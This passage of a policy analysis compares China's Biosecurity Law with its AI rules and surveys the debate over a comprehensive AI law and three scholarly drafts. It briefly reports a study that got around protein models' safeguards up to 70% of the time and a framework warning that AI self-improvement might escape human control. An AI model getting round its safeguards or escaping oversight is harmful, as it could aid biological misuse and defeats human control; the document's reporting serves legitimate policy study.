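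The main exception is the ethics review that began in 2026. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop AI must set up an ethics committee with independent staff and resources. The committee reviews most projects and checks, among other things, whether a model can withstand attempts to manipulate it. Smaller firms can use outside review centres, which the industry ministry is testing in ten provinces and municipalities.

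Three kinds of high-risk research and development also need review by national or provincial experts:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models able to mobilise public opinion or influence social values;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk.

The company's model might belong in the second group, since a capable language model could presumably influence opinion even if nobody outside the company has used it. None of the three groups mentions the ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons. If a model was dangerous only in those ways, the company could apparently go ahead once its own committee approved.

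A biology laboratory planning high-risk work would have had to do more by the same stage. It would have classified the project, written its risk plans, and either obtained approval or filed the project. Any experiment on a highly pathogenic virus would have needed separate provincial approval. The laboratory would also have registered any listed equipment it bought. Computing power is the main physical input to a large model, but the generative AI measures don't require companies to register it, and Article 6 encourages them to share it.

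If the company later opened its model to the public as a chatbot, it would probably have to complete the security assessment and filing. As a "provider", it would also have to meet Article 7's requirements for pre-training, including lawful data sources and consent for personal information. The measures can therefore apply to earlier training, but only because the company later released the model to the public. It is less clear whether they cover selling access to other businesses, because Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a way of providing a service, while Article 2 requires the service to be for the public. Sending the technology abroad would raise separate questions, because China had new AI export controls by late October 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

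Chinese legal and industry experts, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, discussed the exemption in a 2025 article in *Science*. According to Concordia AI's summary, they argued that exempting research and open-source releases helps innovation. They also wanted more caution with frontier models, the most capable ones, because people might misuse open-source versions to cause extreme harm. An open-source model cannot easily be recalled, so a check made only when someone builds a public service on it may come too late.

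### How far the contrast holds

The biology laboratory's duties may be weaker in practice than on paper. The Article 36 risk standards are apparently still missing, and the choice between approval and filing is unsettled. A high-risk project that used no listed pathogen might therefore face little beyond the science ministry's 2017 measures, which are themselves a ministry rule.

China's AI rules are backed by national law. Article 1 of the generative AI measures lists four national laws as their basis, and regulators can use the penalties in those laws. The resulting duties of a public chatbot's provider are probably clearer than those of a biologist trying to classify an unusual experiment.

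The remaining difference is in legal authority. Articles 36 and 38 of the Biosecurity Law would give the ministries a basis for requiring prior approval for a certain type of biological research if they decided it was needed. The CAC has no comparable basis for requiring a licence to train AI models. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law supports more oversight in general terms but does not create a permit, so a training licence would need a new law or at least a State Council regulation.

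### Does the Biosecurity Law reach AI tools for biology?

Some AI models are built for biology. Protein models, for example, learn from large collections of known proteins and can propose new ones. They could speed up the search for medicines, but could also help someone recreate a harmful protein. Researchers from Peking University and other Chinese and American universities tested this risk in 2025 with a set of 429 toxin and viral proteins. Concordia AI reports that the researchers' attempts to get around the models' safeguards succeeded up to 70% of the time.

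Article 85 of the Biosecurity Law defines biotechnology research, development and application. In the National People's Congress translation, the definition covers scientific research and technological development "by recognizing, transforming, synthesizing and using creatures" through science and engineering. It does not mention AI, software or design tools, and there seems to be no public ruling on whether it includes them.

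The Biosecurity Law's definition of biotechnology research can reasonably be read to cover training AI models on biological data. The word "recognizing" suggests that studying organisms can be enough, without altering them, and the phrase "such activities as" leaves room for activities that aren't listed. The definition also doesn't require a laboratory or physical samples. On this reading, a company that trains a model on viral genomes to design new viruses is doing biotechnology research and would have to identify the project's risk class.

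The case against coverage depends on the word "creatures" in the definition of biotechnology research. A protein or toxin is not an organism, and the drafters did not use the wider term "biological factors", which appears in the same article and includes toxins and other bioactive substances. A company could also argue that it was developing software, and that only the customer who used the results in a laboratory was doing biotechnology. A general-purpose chatbot with some knowledge of biology fits the definition even less well. The law most clearly applies once someone starts making or altering an organism, whether or not they used AI to design it.

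Officials could settle much of this without amending the Biosecurity Law. The control lists under Articles 18 and 62 can include technologies, so officials could add certain design tools to them. The security review in Article 20 is broad enough to cover a powerful biological AI model.

Some parts of the Biosecurity Law already apply to AI. Its rules on human genetic resources cover data, so a developer that gives a foreign partner access to Chinese genomic training data must report this in advance. Article 61's ban on helping others acquire biological weapons would cover someone who knowingly used an AI model for that purpose, but it would do little about a developer who released a model without realising what it could do.

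### What Chinese documents say about AI and biological risk

The standards committee raised the issue in the 2024 and 2025 editions of its framework, according to outside analysts. The 2024 edition already listed the risk that AI could help malicious actors gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the 2025 edition discussed catastrophic risks in more depth and included a concern that wider access to biological information would create new ethical risks in biology and genetics.

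TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds a warning that AI systems have begun to speed up their own improvement, and that the pace and direction of change might escape human control. It includes safety guidelines for model research and development, a stage that the generative AI measures mostly do not cover. It also names innovation and development as the first priority. The framework is voluntary, so a developer could ignore the guidelines without breaking any rule.

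Other official documents are less consistent. The State Council Information Office's arms control white paper of November 2025 warned about AI and dual-use chemicals, but its section on biological weapons did not mention AI. Concordia AI suggests that this may reflect a recent workshop on chemical safety that China had co-hosted, since government bodies had raised AI-related biological risks elsewhere. Also in November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a major state think tank, published a 58-page report on AI safety that did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. By September 2026 the topic had become a higher priority, and a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter that month said that China's AI regulator had flagged it together with loss of control.

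Chinese experts have gone further than the official texts. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, argues that AI could lower the technical barriers to bioterrorism, especially when someone has removed a model's safeguards. She also expects AI to improve early warning of outbreaks. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed that countries jointly limit the use of AI in sensitive biological, chemical, nuclear and missile fields.

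Several Chinese institutions have joined foreign ones in asking governments to act. Tianjin University's biosafety research centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). In April 2026 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met foreign colleagues in London and signed a statement on the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). In the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and an American non-profit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, call for biosecurity to become a strategic priority and for coordinated, practical measures against emerging biological risks.

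## The debate over a comprehensive AI law and what the biosecurity precedent suggests

The Chinese government has been planning an AI law, on and off, since 2023, but as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have published a draft. Legal scholars have written several drafts of their own. They disagree about what the law should control, and some other scholars think it is too early for one.

### The official line since 2023

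The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the NPCSC. The 2025 plan no longer named a bill and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, a phrase officials have used ever since. NPC deputies kept proposing an AI law, but Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of it in the NPC committees' latest year-end reports.

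In March 2026, Chinese officials still described their work on AI legislation as "research". Zhao (2026), the NPCSC's chairman, named dozens of laws that the legislature would write or revise that year in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, and said it would also "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence". Three days later, the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up that research (Xinhua, *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026). Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPCSC, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and that China had to find a balance.

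The wording became firmer on 11 May, when the State Council and the NPCSC both published their plans for the year. The State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but only in the preface to its plan. The translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists no AI law among the 14 drafts due to go to the NPCSC or the 28 still in preparation. The plan leaves room for unlisted bills on national security or new technology, and for anything the Party's Central Committee assigns, so an AI bill is still possible.

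The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), dates from December 2025 and was revised in April. Its passage on AI, quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), directs unnamed "relevant parties" to press ahead with research and drafting. The Standing Committee is to review the result if circumstances allow.

Since then most of the public statements have come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planning agency. In July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, called for faster progress on an AI law, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised separate legislation on data, computing power,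 algorithms and important uses of AI. The government therefore seems to want a general law and specialised rules at the same time.

Wang gave no timetable in the remarks Caixin reported. Three days later the NPCSC ended a session in which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but none on AI. It did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

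### Three expert drafts

The scholars' drafts have no legal force, but they are the most detailed public proposals for what an AI law might contain.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) led by Zhou Hui, who criticized the poor coordination of China's AI regulation, published the first version of its Model AI Law in August 2023. Its main idea is a negative list of kinds of AI that would require a permit to develop or provide. Other AI would only have to be filed with the authorities. The draft would also create a national AI office to run the system. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, would have to accept oversight by a body of mostly outsiders.

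Seven experts, including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and an engineer from a state think tank, published a second draft in March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would set up a coordination mechanism over the existing departments, each of which would keep regulating AI in its own field. The Biosecurity Law has a similar arrangement. The draft also includes an expert committee, a monitoring and warning system, and emergency plans. Like the Biosecurity Law, it leaves military activity to the Central Military Commission.

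The two texts differ on permits. Article 49 of the scholars' draft requires a licence only where another law or administrative regulation already does, so it would not give the CAC new power to license model training. The draft instead relies on continuing duties for "critical AI", which covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". Developers and providers of critical AI would have to set up a security department, assess risks at least once a year, report to the authorities and prepare an emergency plan. Providers would also have to register within seven working days of being told that their system qualifies.

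The penalties would be heavier than those for most biosecurity offences. The maximum fine in serious cases is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A company with a turnover of 4 billion yuan could therefore be fined up to 200 million, twenty times the largest fixed fine in the Biosecurity Law. The individuals responsible could be barred from senior posts for "a certain period of time", whereas some biosecurity offences carry a ban of ten years or life.

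The current generative AI measures do not cover a powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff, but this draft might. Its critical AI duties might not apply, because "scale of use" is part of the test and such a model could have few users. Article 77 is more likely to apply, because it doesn't depend on public release. It requires developers of general-purpose AI, defined as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that works in many fields, to carry out regular safety assessments and send the results to the authorities. But Article 95 exempts scientific research on AI, without saying where research ends, and all free and open-source AI. A laboratory could release a model that anyone can download and adapt, and the law would not apply to it at all. The Biosecurity Law, by contrast, is strictest about research.

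Zhejiang University released the newest of the three drafts on 24 September 2026. It has 99 articles, cut down from 174, and its authors visited more than 20 companies while writing it. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) interviewed Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's digital law institute. Sun argues that the danger of AI does not come from how strong a machine is. It comes from a poor match between three things:

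- what the system can carry out by itself, on four levels from assisting a person to acting autonomously;
- how reliable its judgement is, also on four levels;
- how much is at stake in the task, on three levels.

An AI system that reads medical scans quickly could suit routine cases but not rare diseases. Sun would try moving a weak system to easier work before scrapping it. Tasks affecting life and health, personal freedom, employment, law enforcement or public safety would count as high-impact by default, and some uses of AI would be banned. Developers would assess each version for a particular purpose and setting, and reassess it when either changed. Sun admits that his team still has to work out how to test a system's judgement and how large a mismatch would break the rules.

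This approach suits hospitals and courts better than dual-use research. A general model has no single task, and the developer may not know the person who gives it a dangerous one. However, Sun says that grading should account for the greatest harm a system could cause, and that a more capable version may move up a grade. These proposals are much closer to the Biosecurity Law.

| | Biosecurity Law | CASS model law | 2024 scholars' draft | Zhejiang draft |
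|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Mechanism of ministries under a Party body | A national AI office | Mechanism over existing departments | Sun mentions none |
| Permission before starting | Approval or filing for medium-risk and high-risk research | Permit for AI on a negative list, filing for the rest | Only where another law requires it | Graded entry requirements; some uses banned |
| What counts as high risk | Potential harm of the project | Inclusion on the list | Critical AI, partly by size and use | Mainly the task |
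| Continuing duties | Risk control and emergency plans, reports | Outside oversight of foundation models | Yearly assessment, emergency plan, reports | New assessment when the system or task changes |

The CASS draft comes closest to the biosecurity system of prior permission. The 2024 draft copies more of that system's institutions but does not require prior permission.

### Why some scholars would wait

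Zhi Zhenfeng, who like Zhou works at CASS, argued for sectoral rules in his July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. He said China's quick, narrow rules have already dealt with problems such as recommendation algorithms and the abuse of facial recognition. Industries use AI in very different ways, he argued, and a law that tried to cover all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. He would hold off on a national law until officials understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the present rules perform. In the meantime, court cases and local experiments would show what works.

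Recent cases give Zhi some support. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Zhong, 2026) describes a company that sold training data and processed facial data without the required privacy assessment. The police punished it in 2025 without needing an AI law. Shanghai prosecutors found another company's model producing pictures of soldiers smoking or in revealing clothes. These cases involve privacy and banned content, where China already has plenty of law.

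The courts have also been filling gaps in the law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, covering deepfakes, self-driving cars and false statements by chatbots. *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (Cheng, 2026) points out that judges can't refuse to decide a case because the legislature hasn't written a law for it. The guidance ties liability to control. A provider doesn't have to check every output in advance, but it must act once someone whose rights have been infringed complains.

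Zhi accepts much of the argument for a comprehensive AI law and disagrees mainly about timing. He wants the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to move to a higher legal level when the time is right, because that would give them more authority.

### Why others want a framework now

Zeng Lin, a lawyer interviewed by Zhong, gives an example of the problem of authority. The generative AI measures forbid developers from infringing copyright when they train a model, but they are only a departmental rule. A court can use them to judge how careful a developer should have been, but cannot base a finding of infringement directly on them. Settling the copyright question would require a change to the Copyright Law or new guidance from the courts.

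The other common complaint is poor coordination. Chinese departments usually write rules for their own sectors, and Zhong argues that this leaves gaps when a risk crosses several of them. This approach can also produce too many rules in one area. Scholars interviewed in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) say that companies have complained of duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch, with small firms carrying a heavy burden, and that the Zhejiang draft responds to this. A general law could therefore make compliance easier for some businesses.

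Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, also spoke to Legal Daily. In the Chinese interview, he praises the existing methods but wants legislation to concentrate on a top-level framework that sets out the values everyone in the industry must respect and who has the power to decide what. He doesn't argue that legislation for individual sectors should come first, though people sometimes read him as an ally of Zhi. The English version, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), merges the two men's answers.

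The best argument for acting early is that courts can't repair some harms afterwards. A judge can order a company to take down a fake video, but the guidance on disputes is of little use once a model has helped someone make a weapon. Several of Zhong's interviewees mention the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to control at the start, when nobody knows what it will do, but difficult to control by the time they know. Under Zhi's three conditions, China would wait for knowledge that may come too late. But a law written now could set the wrong thresholds, and the three drafts show that even supporters of a law have not agreed on what to measure.

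Zhong reports an early consensus among scholars that China can't write a comprehensive AI law in a single step, but can't leave AI unregulated either. A short framework law with detailed rules to follow would fit that view, and the Biosecurity Law more or less took that form.

### Would AI follow the same path?

Shen Chunyao, who chairs the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission, discussed biosecurity and AI in a 2025 People's Daily article, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Shen Chunyao on the Future of China's National Security Legislative System*. He lists the Biosecurity Law with the laws on cybersecurity, data security, nuclear safety and the deep seabed as part of a legal system for new areas of national security. He concludes that China has "effectively filled" the gaps in its security legislation and basically built its "four beams and eight pillars", the main frame of a traditional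 house. He later names AI, along with cloud computing, big data and blockchain, as a subject that lawmakers should watch and study. In November 2026, Wang of the NDRC used the same image for a framework of AI law that China had yet to build.

Shen draws no lesson for AI from biosecurity, so any lesson has to come from the two legislative histories. One parallel is encouraging for supporters of an AI law, because it suggests that a bill's low position in a plan is a poor guide to what will happen after a shock. The biosecurity bill went from the lowest tier of the five-year plan to adoption in 25 months, and moved fastest after the pandemic and Xi's call made it urgent.

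Shen also describes a "green channel" in the current five-year plan, which lists 140 projects but allows the NPCSC to take up unlisted ones that concern national security. If the leadership came to see AI mainly as a security problem, an AI bill would not have to wait for the next plan.

The pandemic, however, sped up a bill that had already had its first reading. No official draft of an AI law has been made public and no drafter has been named, so if a crisis came next month, the AI bill would be at an earlier stage than the biosecurity bill was in January 2020. If the NPCSC held a first reading in February 2027 and then moved as fast as it did on biosecurity, the law would pass in early 2028.

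Pressure from Xi has not been enough to produce a comprehensive AI law. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's leading body, to step up work on AI laws, regulations, policies, standards of use and ethical rules. Over the next nineteen months, the NPCSC added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law but passed no separate AI law. Xi had asked for the Biosecurity Law by name, but he left open which kind of AI rule should come first. China also doesn't seem to have had a domestic AI accident that caused anything like the alarm over the gene-edited babies, let alone the pandemic.

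Biosecurity was also an easier subject to legislate on. Officials disagreed about penalties and the wording of principles, but nobody had to be persuaded that a plague or an escaped virus was dangerous, and China had sorted pathogens into four groups since 2004. The AI drafts sort by list, size or task. Biosecurity also had more existing law to build on. This difference has shrunk since 2023 because the CAC and the ministries have written many AI rules that could be consolidated, although most are at the lowest legal level.

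Commercial pressure is probably the larger obstacle. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Jiang told the July briefing that AI-related industries had grown by more than 30% and cited an estimate that the national computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment during the current five-year plan. The Biosecurity Law also promotes its industry, but it was shaped by a legislative committee and the security leadership, whereas the agency that speaks most in public about AI is responsible for economic growth. The resulting bill may well put promotion first and leave new permits to later rules.

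Passing a comprehensive AI law would settle less than its supporters hope. The Biosecurity Law's risk standards for research still seem to be missing after more than five years, and all three AI drafts would leave similar work to officials. The 2024 draft, for example, requires them to decide how large a foundation model must be before the stricter duties apply. A threshold for computing power could be out of date before its rule takes effect, whereas a list of dangerous viruses can stay useful for years with small updates.
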